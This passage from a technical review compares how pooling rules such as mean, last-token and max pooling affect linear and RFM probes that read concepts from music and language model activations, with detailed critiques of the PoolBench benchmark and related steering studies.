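The linear probe's average on SynTheory is 0.257 below the mean-pooled RFM's and 0.091 below the last-token RFM's. The paper doesn't state whether the linear probe used mean pooling or the last token, so it is unclear whether the choice of probe or the choice of readout matters more. Switching the RFM from mean pooling to the last token lowers its average by 0.166. Replacing the RFM with a linear probe lowers the average by 0.257 if the linear probe used mean pooling, but by only 0.091 if it used the last token.

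The linear probe scores higher than the last-token RFM on notes (0.761 to 0.734) and tempo (0.972 to 0.959). It would be slightly surprising if the less flexible probe did better with the same input, so it seems more likely that the linear probe used mean pooling. But linear probes sometimes beat RFMs on identical activations, as Beaglehole and colleagues found on one of their hallucination tasks.

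It is also uncertain how Zhao and colleagues fitted the linear probe. They write that they left out logistic probes because some failed to converge, so the linear probe was probably a linear regression. Beaglehole and colleagues also distinguish linear from logistic regression. Their linear regression predicts the labels by least squares, with a penalty chosen from eleven values on validation data. Their logistic regression uses a software library's default settings, except in one step where they raised the iteration limit to make it converge.

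### Why the linear probe fails on scales

The linear probe scores 0.158 on scales, barely above the 0.143 expected from guessing, possibly because no weighted sum of the activations can identify the scale. If the activations represent a scale's root and its collection of notes as separate parts that are added together, a linear probe scores at chance, for the same reason as in the constructed interval example.

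The linear probe's 0.618 on intervals seems at first to count against this, because intervals pose the same problem. But a linear probe can subtract two notes if the activation holds their pitches as magnitudes, and the same trick is much harder with scales. Add up the seven notes of each scale in semitones above its root:

| Locrian | Phrygian | Aeolian | Dorian | Mixolydian | Ionian | Lydian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
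| 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 39 |

The pitches in each scale add up to one semitone more than those in the scale before it, so neighbouring scales differ in average pitch by only a seventh of a semitone, while neighbouring intervals differ by a whole semitone. If the activations record pitch height only roughly, a linear probe could therefore identify many intervals but almost no scales.

The other possibility is that the fit failed and a better linear probe would succeed. A general failure is unlikely, since the same row includes a score of 0.972 on tempo, higher than the feed-forward probe's. But each concept has its own probe, and the logistic probes failed to converge, which shows that these activations were not always easy to fit.

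The 0.158 might reflect a weakness of least squares, even if the activations were linearly readable. Suppose the activation recorded precisely how far a scale's average pitch lies above its root, so that the seven scales fell at equal steps along a line. A least-squares probe fits a straight line to each scale's 0-or-1 label. The lines for Locrian and Lydian have the steepest slopes, so one of those two always has the highest prediction, except for a tie at the exact centre, and the probe would almost never pick the five scales in between. A logistic probe could separate all seven because it can give the middle scales higher constants.

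To decide between these explanations, one could average the activations at each layer, rescale each coordinate to a similar range, and train a seven-class logistic probe until its loss stops falling, with the penalty chosen on validation clips. The loss is convex, so a converged probe is the best linear fit for that penalty. If it still scored about 0.15, even on its training clips with almost no penalty, the seven scales would not be linearly readable from the mean. A score of 0.8 would mean the published figure came from the fit or from a different readout.

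If the result stayed near chance, training the probe on all 84 combinations of root and scale would show why. If that probe did well once its predictions were merged into the seven scales, the activations would hold the root and the collection in linearly readable form, and the seven-class probe would have failed only because it could not combine them.

Wei and colleagues included linear probes and two-layer networks in their search over settings at a single layer. They chose the network but did not report the linear scores, and none of the ICLR reviewers asked about them.

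### From synthetic clips to generated music

SynTheory's clips are much simpler than most music, so a probe that scores well on them may not recognise the same concept in other music. Zhao and colleagues encountered this problem when they used their mean-pooled probes to check whether steering had worked. They steered MusicGen towards each class in turn, generated 250 clips per class, and counted how often the probe identified the intended class. The figures below for steered clips are from the strongest steering setting.

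| Concept | Chance | SynTheory test clips | Steered clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.083 | 0.850 | 0.824 |
| Chords | 0.25 | 0.984 | 0.344 |
| Time signatures | 0.125 | 0.900 | 0.245 |
| Intervals | 0.083 | 0.975 | 0.223 |
| Scales | 0.143 | 0.956 | 0.176 |
| Chord progressions | 0.053 | 0.943 | 0.114 |

Notes have the lowest score on SynTheory and by far the highest after steering. A low figure in the last column can mean that the steering failed, that the probe missed a concept that was present, or both. When a reviewer asked why steering seemed to work better in the audio examples than in the table, Zhao and colleagues attributed the low figures partly to the difference between SynTheory and generated music.

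They then added checks that do not use the probes. For notes, they measured whether the target pitch class had the most energy in the audio. It did in 66.5 per cent of clips at the strongest setting, compared with 36.0 per cent when they named the note in the text prompt. For chords, a separate chord-recognition program found the target in 35.0 per cent of clips, almost the same as the probe's 34.4. So at least for chords, the low figure seems to reflect weak steering more than a poor probe. The evidence for intervals is less clear. In a listening test, 12 participants rated both audio quality and how well each clip matched the target. Steered interval clips averaged 70.3 and unsteered ones 54.8. They had no independent check for scales or progressions.

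### Results on real music

Zhao and colleagues also tested their method on MusicBench, a collection of real music labelled for tempo, notes and keys. They averaged MusicGen large's activations and trained new RFMs on 70 per cent of the data. The probes reached 75.3 per cent accuracy on notes and 67.5 per cent on keys. These results show that the procedure works on real recordings, but not that a probe trained on SynTheory would work on them, because the new probes were trained and tested on MusicBench.

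Accuracy on notes fell by about ten points from the 85.0 per cent reached on SynTheory. Tempo performance fell much further. Its mean squared error was 0.862, where always guessing the average should give about 1. This corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.14, compared with 0.985 on SynTheory. SynTheory's tempo clips contain only a click on each beat. Real music has notes between the beats and beats without notes, so a probe that relies on how often sounds occur would often be wrong.

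The scores for notes and keys are hard to judge without a baseline. The paper does not report how often the most common note or key occurs in MusicBench, or how well chroma features would score. In Castellon and colleagues' tests, chroma was only about ten points behind Jukebox at detecting keys. The paper also gives no last-token, linear or feed-forward results for MusicBench, so the size of the pooling gap on real music is unknown.

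## How pooling rules compare on language models

Agarwal's benchmark, PoolBench, extends the comparison from MusicGen to text, testing 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three language models. In its main result, averaging beats the last token by a small margin, but much of that margin seems to come from faults in the benchmark. The last token beats max pooling in another study from 2026, and the best rule depends on the topic in a third.

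### The design of PoolBench

The three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The 37,693 passages come from 20 public datasets, and most are 300 to 500 tokens long. The texts for toxicity and deference (polite messages versus neutral or rude ones) are shorter. The minimum length for toxicity is 15 to 30 tokens, and the deference messages have 8 to 128. Most concepts have about 700 positive and 700 negative training passages.

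For ten concepts, the negatives are separate texts, often from a different source. For academic tone, the positives are abstracts of scientific papers and the negatives are Reddit posts. For bureaucratic style, they are US bills and Yelp reviews. For the other seven (hedging, causation, contrast, conditionality, legal formality, frustration and negation), Agarwal made each negative by rewriting a positive. For conditionality, the rewrite removes words such as "if" and turns the clauses into plain statements. The two versions have the same topic and differ in length by at most 25 tokens.

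For each model, Agarwal tried three layers and kept the one where mean pooling scored best. This could favour rules that resemble the mean, because last-token readout may work best at a different layer. Agarwal reports correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between scores at different layers, but these are calculated across every combination of concept and rule. Scores range from about 0.4 to 1.0 across concepts, while most rules average within 0.02 of each other, so the correlations would stay high even if the rules ranked differently at each layer.

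The paper describes each score as the AUROC of a logistic probe under five-fold cross-validation. This procedure divides the training passages into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. But the leaderboard's average for each model matches, to four decimal places, the figure that the paper gives elsewhere for a simpler method, the difference of means:

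w = (mean of the positive activations) − (mean of the negative activations)

The score of a new passage is then w · h, where h is its pooled activation. The leaderboard therefore seems to rank the pooling rules by how well the simple direction w separates the classes.

### The leaderboard

The table shows 14 of the 19 rules. The other five are close variants of the mean, such as averaging over only the content words or only the last piece of each word, and their average scores are between 0.768 and 0.770.

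| Rule | Llama | Gemma | Mistral | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment-wise (four segments, then averaged) | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Attention heads with the best probe accuracy | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.776 | 0.773 |
| Weighted by attention received | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.771 | 0.770 |
| Mean | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Last 16 tokens | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.766 |
| Random | 0.766 | 0.772 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
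| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Last 8 tokens | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.744 | 0.761 |
| Last 4 tokens | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.760 |
| Max | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.748 |
| Named entities only | 0.743 | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.738 |
| "CLS" | 0.662 | 0.667 | 0.661 | 0.663 |
| Weighted towards rare words | 0.592 | 0.612 | 0.613 | 0.606 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

The first ten rules lie within about 0.03 of each other. Segment-wise pooling leads the last token by 0.016 and the mean by 0.010. On Llama, the last token beats the mean by almost 0.01.

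The first token scores 0.5 because its activation is the same for every passage. Every passage opens with the same marker, and causal attention prevents that token from drawing on anything later.

Some of the other rules can't have worked as the paper defines them:

- The "CLS" rule has the same definition as the first-token rule, yet it averages 0.663 instead of 0.502. It may have read the first real token of the text.
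- The random rule supposedly keeps one token chosen at random. On Llama it scores 0.9998 on academic tone and 0.877 on film-review sentiment, almost exactly the same as the mean. An average over many random tokens would behave like this, but a single token probably would not.
- On Gemma, the attention-head rule and the attention-weighted rule have identical scores, both overall and concept by concept, so one of them seems to have run in place of the other.

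Agarwal reports a similar failure for a rule based on grammatical links between words. It found no links in any passage, so it defaulted to the mean every time.

Weighting towards rare words scores only 0.515 on academic tone with Llama, where the mean scores 0.9998. This may be due more to the dataset than to the weighting. The rule also removes the direction in which the pooled activations vary most, and when half the passages are scientific abstracts and half are Reddit posts, that direction could easily be the difference between the two sources. On toxicity with Gemma, the rule scores 0.934, higher than any other.

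### Why segment-wise pooling should not win

Agarwal's segment-wise rule averages its four segment means into one vector. On passages of 300 tokens or more, that vector is nearly identical to the mean, so the two rules should score about the same.

On conditionality, segment-wise pooling scores 0.492 on Llama, compared with 0.416 for mean pooling. The scores are 0.534 and 0.421 on Gemma, and 0.527 and 0.406 on Mistral. Segment-wise pooling gives each token more weight when its segment has fewer tokens, although Agarwal suggests that it gives less weight to tokens in a small segment at the edge of a passage.

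One possible explanation is a bug in which the code rounded the segment length down and treated the leftover tokens as a fifth segment. A passage of 303 tokens would then have four segments of 75 and one of 3. The last three tokens would receive a fifth of the total weight, about 20 times as much per token as in the mean. This would make segment-wise pooling a blend of the mean and a short trailing window, and its conditionality scores do lie between those of the two rules on all three models. This is only a guess, but anyone could check it, because Agarwal has released the code and the activations.

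### Scores below chance

On five of the rewritten concepts, nearly every rule scores well below 0.5. Averaged over rules and models, the AUROC is 0.389 for causation, 0.405 for hedging, 0.408 for contrast, 0.412 for legal formality and only slightly higher for negation. With 700 passages per class, the standard error is about 0.015, so a score of 0.41 is about six standard errors below chance, and something must be pushing the probe towards the wrong answer. Agarwal instead describes these scores as near chance and concludes that the models do not represent the concepts in a readable form.

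The rewritten pairs could do this. The paper does not mention keeping both versions of a passage in the same fold. If passages were assigned to folds at random, about 80 per cent of test passages have their other version in the training set, with the opposite label.

Suppose the two versions have almost the same activation x, measured from the average over all passages. If the positive version is among the n positive training passages, it adds x/n to the direction w. When the probe scores the negative version, this part of w contributes

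(x/n) · x = |x|²/n

which is always positive, so it makes the negative passage look more like a positive one. If the negative version is in the training set instead, the sign flips and the positive passage looks more negative. Unless the concept itself leaves a strong enough trace to outweigh this, the AUROC falls below 0.5.

Two other results fit this explanation. The first-token rule, whose activation can't identify a passage, stays between 0.49 and 0.51 on these concepts. The feed-forward probe scores even lower than the linear one, by up to 0.18, which would put its AUROC at little more than 0.2. A probe that is better at memorising passages would be more confident in the wrong label. If the probes were only failing to find the concept, both would score about 0.5.

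The low scores therefore don't show whether the models represent causation or hedging, and they also distort the leaderboard. A rule that scores 0.44 may not detect the concept better than one that scores 0.41. It may just make individual passages harder to recognise. Five of these concepts, plus conditionality, where the mean also scores about 0.41, account for nearly 90% of segment-wise pooling's lead over the mean on Llama and almost all of it on Gemma. On the other eleven concepts, the lead averages 0.002 on Llama and less than 0.001 on Gemma.

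### Where the choice of rule matters

Six of those eleven concepts are too easy to be informative. On academic tone, bureaucratic style, code documentation, depression, narrative and planning, most rules that read the whole passage score above 0.98. A probe may only need to recognise the source or its formatting. On planning, even the "CLS" rule, which may read a single token near the start, scores 1.000 on both Llama and Gemma.

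Agarwal looks for the practical difference in six concepts of medium difficulty, where segment-wise pooling supposedly beats last-token readout by 0.042 to 0.113 AUROC for every concept and model. The individual scores are as follows.

| Concept | Llama: segment-wise | Llama: mean | Llama: last token | Gemma: segment-wise | Gemma: mean | Gemma: last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
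| Deference | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Frustration | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Numerical precision | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Conditionality | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Segment-wise pooling scores higher than the last token in nine of these twelve comparisons, but its lead falls within the claimed range only on toxicity, at 0.075 and 0.067. In the other seven, it leads by 0.007 to 0.041. The last token scores higher in the remaining three, by 0.037 on sentiment with Llama and by 0.200 and 0.220 on conditionality.

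Conditionality also explains why last-token readout scores higher than mean pooling on Llama's leaderboard. Without that concept, mean pooling averages 0.789 and last-token readout averages 0.782.

For conditionality, averaging the last four tokens works best on all three models, at 0.75 to 0.81, which is odd because a word such as "if" can occur anywhere in a passage. Rewriting the passages or cutting them to length may have left some mark at the end of the text. It is hard to tell whether they did, because the split pairs can lower the score of any rule that identifies the passage well.

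Across the five concepts other than conditionality, mean pooling beats last-token readout by an average of about 0.01 on Llama and 0.04 on Gemma. This is a fairer estimate of the gain from mean pooling on PoolBench, and it is much smaller than the gap on SynTheory's scales. Toxicity has the biggest gain although its texts can be very short, so the gain doesn't simply grow with length.

Further improvement may be possible. Agarwal also weighted tokens by a measure of their influence that requires a backward pass through the model. This weighting beat the best pooling rule by the widest margins on deference, toxicity and frustration.

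### The significance test and the linearity check

To test whether the rules differ, Agarwal ranks them within each combination of concept and model and compares their average ranks. A difference is significant if it exceeds 8.07 places. Segment-wise pooling has an average rank of 4.70, the mean 6.97 and the last token 13.12. Segment-wise pooling's lead of 8.42 places over the last token is therefore significant, but the mean's lead of 6.15 is not. The overall p-value of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ is little help in comparing these three rules, since many of the significant pairs involve the rules at the bottom of the table.

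The choice of concepts weakens the test further. By the paper's account, it covers only the 11 concepts that passed a check for linearity. Six of them are the easy ones and three (causation, contrast and hedging) score below chance. That leaves numerical precision and conditionality. Toxicity, deference, frustration and sentiment, where one would most want to know the answer, are all excluded. (Elsewhere, the paper describes the average ranks as covering all 17 concepts.)

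The linearity check compares a feed-forward probe with a linear one on mean-pooled activations:

gap = AUROC of the feed-forward probe − AUROC of the linear probe

Agarwal classes a concept as non-linear if the gap is at least 0.03. Six concepts are said to exceed this threshold on Llama and Gemma, including legal formality and negation. But the same paragraph contradicts this by listing both of these in a group with negative gaps, ranging from −0.008 to −0.18. The paper is also inconsistent about Mistral: five concepts fail the check in the main text, but all six pass in an appendix.

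A positive gap on toxicity, deference, frustration or sentiment would mean that a feed-forward probe reads that concept from the mean better than a linear probe does. The ranking of the pooling rules might then depend on the probe, and PoolBench ranks them only with a linear direction.

### Pooling against the method of building a direction

Agarwal also compares four ways to build the direction w, averaging over all concepts and pooling rules. The difference of means has an AUROC of 0.737, logistic regression 0.731, the main direction of variation 0.706, and a method from representation engineering (RepE) 0.591. The gap between the difference of means and RepE is 0.147, about nine times the 0.016 gap between segment-wise pooling and the last token. Agarwal concludes that the method matters far more than the pooling rule.

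The ratio depends on which gaps are used. It compares the gap between the best and worst methods with the gap between the best pooling rule and one from the middle of the table. The gap between the best and worst pooling rules is 0.278, nearly twice the gap between the best and worst methods. The two strongest methods, the difference of means and logistic regression, differ by only 0.006, less than half the gap between segment-wise pooling and the last token. A safer conclusion would be to avoid RepE and the first token in this setting.

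### Easy to detect, hard to steer

In PoolBench's steering test, Agarwal adds each concept direction to the model's activations, generates text, and uses a separate classifier to count the tokens that express the concept. The score is the rise in that count divided by the total number of tokens.

Most of the steering effects are tiny, and some have the wrong sign. With mean pooling, the AUROC for academic tone is at least 0.9998 on all three models, but steering changes its share of tokens by +0.044 on Llama, −0.067 on Gemma and +0.071 on Mistral. For bureaucratic style on Llama, the AUROC is 1.000, but steering lowers the share by 0.095. The attention-based rules rank second and third for detection, yet their steering effects on Llama and Gemma are near zero or negative. Plain averages are the most consistent, but the differences between rules, about 0.005 to 0.015, are hardly larger than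 the noise from generating text.

Agarwal blames a fundamental limit in how the models represent the concepts, but a less drastic explanation may lie in the dataset. A direction that separates scientific abstracts from Reddit posts reflects every difference between them, including topic and formatting, so pushing the model along it may not make its prose more academic. The choice of layer could also matter. The layer used on Llama, 31, appears to be the last of the model's 32 if the numbering starts at zero. A vector added at the last layer can shift the next-token probabilities, but there are no later layers to process it.

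A more general reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ. When λ is small, w gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot.

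As a constructed example, suppose the class means differ by 2 on each of two coordinates, and the variance within each class is 4 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. The difference of means weights both equally, so the projected means are 4 apart with a standard deviation of √5. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.90. Dividing each difference by its variance gives weights of 0.5 and 2, which raises the AUROC to about 0.94, but the new direction no longer points from one class mean to the other.

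Sadeghi and Becker measured probing and steering along the whole family of directions for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction would look better just because it was applied more strongly. Across ten depths in each of three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 cases. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference of means, though this gain shrank or vanished when they used matched texts for probing and steering.

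This can explain why a good probe might steer badly, but not the weak effects in PoolBench, which already uses the difference of means. Steering with that direction can have a large effect in other settings. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for "unknown" from activations at the last token of factual questions and steered the models along it. The share of refusals to answer rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on questions where it had consistently given the same wrong answer.

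### The last token against the maximum

Sadeghi and Becker used last-token readout throughout and checked it against max pooling. They read activations from one layer, a little under halfway through the model, in each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. The truthfulness texts were TruthfulQA questions, each followed by a true or false answer, and the sentiment texts were 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive.

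The last token separated the classes better than max pooling in all six combinations of concept and model. In PoolBench, max pooling also does worse than the last token on average. The six comparisons do not show that the last token would beat mean pooling. In the true-or-false texts, the last token is the end of the answer being judged, which favours it.

### Classifying sentences inside a prompt

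*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* compares the last token, the mean and the maximum on a different task, detecting whether a single sentence from a company report or news article concerns environmental, social or governance matters. Human experts labeled 2,000 sentences for each topic. The four models are Gemma-4-31B-it, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen-3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

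The researchers placed each sentence in a prompt that described the topic and asked whether the sentence was about it, so the last token came after the question. They trained one linear probe per layer and another classifier that combined the probes' scores. The accuracies on social matters were as follows.

| Model | Last token | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4% | 91.2% | 92.1% |
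| Qwen-3-8B | 90.3% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 90.5% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 91.3% | 91.5% | 92.0% |

The order is the same for all four models, but the largest gap is only 1.9 percentage points. On environmental matters, the rules are even closer. The last token has the highest score, 95.1 per cent with Qwen-3-8B, compared with 95.0 for max pooling and 94.2 for mean pooling on the same model. With Llama and Qwen-3-14B, max pooling is 0.2 points ahead of the last token. The paper's conclusion that the last token is best on environmental matters is therefore based on a difference of 0.1 points in one model. On governance, max pooling with Llama has the best score, 86.4 per cent, which is 0.4 points above the last token.

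The wording of the prompt can matter more than the pooling rule. The researchers tried seven versions of the prompt on governance, including one with only the sentence and no question. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst versions.

| Model | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Qwen-3-8B | 3.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 4.8 points | 1.6 points |

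With Gemma, the last token scored between 83.0 and 87.8 per cent depending on the prompt, and the mean scored between 85.4 and 87.0. The last token beat the mean only when the prompt was well chosen. For all three models, the last token scored lowest on the bare sentence. PoolBench uses bare passages, so its results may understate how well the last token works when a question follows the text.

The study also compared linear probes with concept vectors from a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). The linear probe was more accurate than the top concept vector in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by 4.3 points on average, when both used the same training and test sentences. But the researchers scored each sentence by its similarity to the vector, so the comparison tests the RFM's directions rather than its full non-linear predictor. The result doesn't contradict the RFM's high scores on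 MusicGen.

### Measuring how much of a text concerns a topic

Monitoring may require estimating how much of a document concerns a topic, not just whether the topic occurs. To test whether a probe can do this, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* builds artificial ten-sentence paragraphs with k sentences on the topic. It then measures the rank correlation between the probe's score and k, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

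The mean-pooled probe reached correlations of 0.82 to 0.93 across the twelve combinations of model and topic. Probes that used whichever rule had been most accurate on single sentences, usually the maximum or the last token, reached 0.61 to 0.89. For Gemma on environmental matters, the mean reached 0.93 and the last token 0.80, although the last token had been more accurate on single sentences. On five-sentence paragraphs, the ranges were closer, at 0.77 to 0.90 for the mean and 0.72 to 0.86 for the other rules.

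A linear probe's score on the mean activation is the average of its per-token scores, so it rises roughly in proportion to the share of the text that concerns the topic. The maximum per-token score can be high after one relevant sentence and then has little room to rise.

### Which rule won under which conditions

The table brings these results together with Ennadir and colleagues' scores for Llama 3 8B.

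| Task and text | Models | Best rule | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity in comments, some very short | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B | A close relative of the mean on Llama; weighting towards rare words on Gemma | Mean about 0.07 AUROC above the last token |
| Deference, frustration and numerical precision, mostly 300–500 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Varies; on Llama, max for numerical precision and the last 16 tokens for frustration | Mean 0.003 to 0.034 AUROC above the last token |
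| Film-review sentiment, 300–500 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Last token | 0.056 AUROC above the mean |
| Film-review sentiment, 300–500 tokens | Gemma-2-9B | Segment-wise | Mean 0.017 AUROC above the last token |
| Conditional wording, 300–500 tokens, with doubtful test folds | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B | Last four tokens | 0.33 to 0.40 AUROC above the mean |
| True and false answers; Yelp reviews | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B-it | Last token, compared only with max | Last token ahead in all six cases |
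| Environmental content, one sentence in a prompt | Four models, 8B to 31B | Last token or max | Less than 1 point of accuracy |
| Social content, one sentence in a prompt | The same four models | Max | 0.7 to 1.9 points above the last token |
| Share of a ten-sentence paragraph on a topic | The same four models | Mean | Correlations of 0.82 to 0.93, against 0.61 to 0.89 |
| Banking queries | Llama 3 8B | Mean | 42.5 points above the last token |
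| Tweet sentiment | Llama 3 8B | Mean | 6.9 points above the last token |
| Predicting the next token | Llama 3 8B | Last token | 34.6 points above the mean |

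## Why the last token can fall short, and when it is enough

The last of a clip's 200 positions in MusicGen can draw on all the others, but in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, reading only that position cut accuracy on scales from 0.956 to 0.546. Access to the earlier notes doesn't guarantee that the last activation represents the scale in a form a probe can read. At least four factors could explain the drop: the training objective, the model's ability to look back at earlier positions, where the clip ends, and the noise in any single activation. More than one can apply at once, and the published experiments only partly separate them.

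### What next-token training rewards

An activation in the final layer affects only the model's prediction of the next token, because no later layers use it. The training objective therefore favours keeping a concept in that activation only when the concept helps with that prediction.

Hu, Ahn and colleagues make this argument precise in *The Belief State Transformer* (2024). They call a vector a belief state if it contains all the information from the past needed to sample continuations with the right probabilities. They prove that a transformer can predict every next token perfectly even if its final-layer activations are not belief states.

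Suppose a piece plays a melody in major or minor, rests for a bar, then repeats the melody. Halfway through the rest, the next 20 milliseconds are silent in both cases, so a perfect predictor can have the same final-layer activation for both modes. When the melody returns, attention can retrieve the mode from earlier positions. If the activations are the same and the clip ends during the rest, a last-token probe on the final layer performs at chance, but the mean still includes activations from the melody. Hu and colleagues prove the same result for models trained to predict several tokens ahead, and this example extends to those models if the rest is long enough.

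The theorem shows that a model can lose the concept in this way, but not that trained models do. If they do, last-token readout should work well when the concept affects the next token and badly when it doesn't. Ennadir and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B fit this prediction, since last-token readout was the best of their four fixed rules at predicting the next token and the worst at classifying texts.

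*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents. Its method tries to find the step where an agent's attempt at a task went wrong, using each step's activations but no step-level labels. Averaging over a step's tokens was more accurate than using its last token in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, and equally accurate in the eighth. The average gain was about 8 percentage points, and the largest was from 24.8 to 40.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that the state at the final token "mostly reflects what comes next", but the comparison doesn't test that explanation directly.

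Last-token readout can work well in deeper layers, even though predicting the next token matters more there. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) used probes to detect rhetorical questions in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Mean pooling made the signal readable in earlier layers, but last-token readout was generally better in deeper ones, with an AUROC of about 0.8. The paper attributes this to the last position needing several layers to gather context from the others. Rhetorical questions may be a favourable case for last-token readout, because whether a question is rhetorical affects what is likely to follow it.

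### Earlier activations remain available

A concept that matters for predictions much later in the sequence may still be missing from the latest activation. A recurrent neural network, an older design for processing sequences, passes a single state from each step to the next, so it loses anything that state leaves out. A transformer can read from earlier positions at any later step. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that this access removes any pressure to compress the past into one vector.

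They tested the idea by adding that pressure during training. A small extra network had to predict the model's next final-layer activation from the current activation and the next token, without access to earlier positions. They prove that if both this prediction and next-token prediction are perfect, the model's activations are belief states. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses the same objective for the same reason.

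Teoh and colleagues then trained models on short stories, froze them, and used linear probes to predict the tokens 1 to 20 positions ahead from a single activation. Probes on the model with the extra objective predicted the next token as well as probes on an ordinary transformer, and predicted later tokens better. Ordinary training therefore seems to leave some information about the rest of the story out of the latest activation, or to make it harder for a linear probe to read.

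Their experiment with routes through Manhattan is weaker evidence. Both the ordinary transformer and the model with the extra objective always chose a legal next turn. When two routes reached the same intersection and had the same destination, the ordinary transformer produced identical continuations in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for the other model. The ordinary transformer's activations also occupied about three times as many effective dimensions (160 against 53), so they were a less compact summary of the current location. But they could still contain the location along with superfluous details about the route.

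If a model relies on information from earlier tokens, replacing only the last token's activation should have little effect as long as later layers can still attend to those tokens. Silberschein and colleagues found this in Aria, where replacing that activation made little difference in the first six layers.

### Where the clip happens to end

MusicGen's last position covers only the final 20 milliseconds of Wei and colleagues' four-second clips, which could contain the start of a note, the tail of a fading one, or silence. The last activation has to represent the information required to continue the audio from there, which may have little to do with the label for the whole clip.

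If this explanation is right, last-token scores should change when the same clip ends slightly earlier or later, and losses should be smaller for concepts that stay constant throughout the clip. Tempo fits, since it had the smallest gap in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. But single notes and chords, which SynTheory repeats on every beat, still lost about 0.12 in accuracy, so the clip's ending is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

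In text, the last token is often a punctuation mark. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compared mean pooling with last-token readout for building vectors that steer a model towards a particular language. Mean pooling worked better, and the researchers suggest that last-token readout is sensitive to closing punctuation. A full stop looks the same in English and Spanish, while almost every word shows which language the sentence is in. The experiments tested steering, not probes, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a probe would work.

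### One position is one noisy sample

A single activation also reflects details specific to its position, such as the exact word or the phase of a sound wave. If this noise were the main problem, averaging a few neighbouring positions should help.

In Agarwal's PoolBench results, averaging the last four or eight tokens scored slightly lower than using the last token alone, and averaging the last 16 scored only slightly higher. The four-token average would score even lower without the concept of conditionality, on which it did unusually well. The benchmark's faulty concepts make small differences unreliable, but there is no sign of a large gain from smoothing out local noise.

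Neighbouring tokens may share much of their noise, and the earlier signal-to-noise calculation showed that averaging removes little of the noise they share. Tokens from distant parts of a text may share less noise and may also contain different information about the concept. When averaging helps, it is hard to tell whether the improvement comes from less noise or from the additional information.

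### Averaging the tokens a model generates

The most detailed study of this question is Wang, Isola and Cheung's *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (ICML 2026). They gave 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia to the language model Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine each scene. The model wrote 128 tokens per caption, and they recorded the final-layer activation at each token.

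They tested, without training a probe, whether captions with similar activations belonged to images that looked similar, using the image model DINOv2 to measure image similarity. Their measure of agreement, debiased centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two tables, each listing the similarity between every pair of examples. It is 1 if the tables have the same structure and averages about 0 if they are unrelated.

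| Readout of the generated tokens | Alignment with the images |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.411 |
| Max | 0.351 |
| Weighted by attention | 0.293 |
| Best single position | 0.291 |

Wang and colleagues picked the best single position after measuring all 128. This favored the single position over the mean, so the mean's lead is convincing. However, they used the same position number for every caption, regardless of which word fell there. Choosing the most informative word in each text might do better.

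They also compared the readouts by finding the ten nearest captions to each caption and the ten nearest images to its image. The two lists overlapped by an average of 12.1 per cent with mean pooling, but only 2.9 per cent with the last generated token. The cut-off after 128 tokens may explain part of this difference. In one of their sample outputs, the text discusses a closed power station in Dublin and stops at the word "Now", before describing the scene, so the last token is arbitrary.

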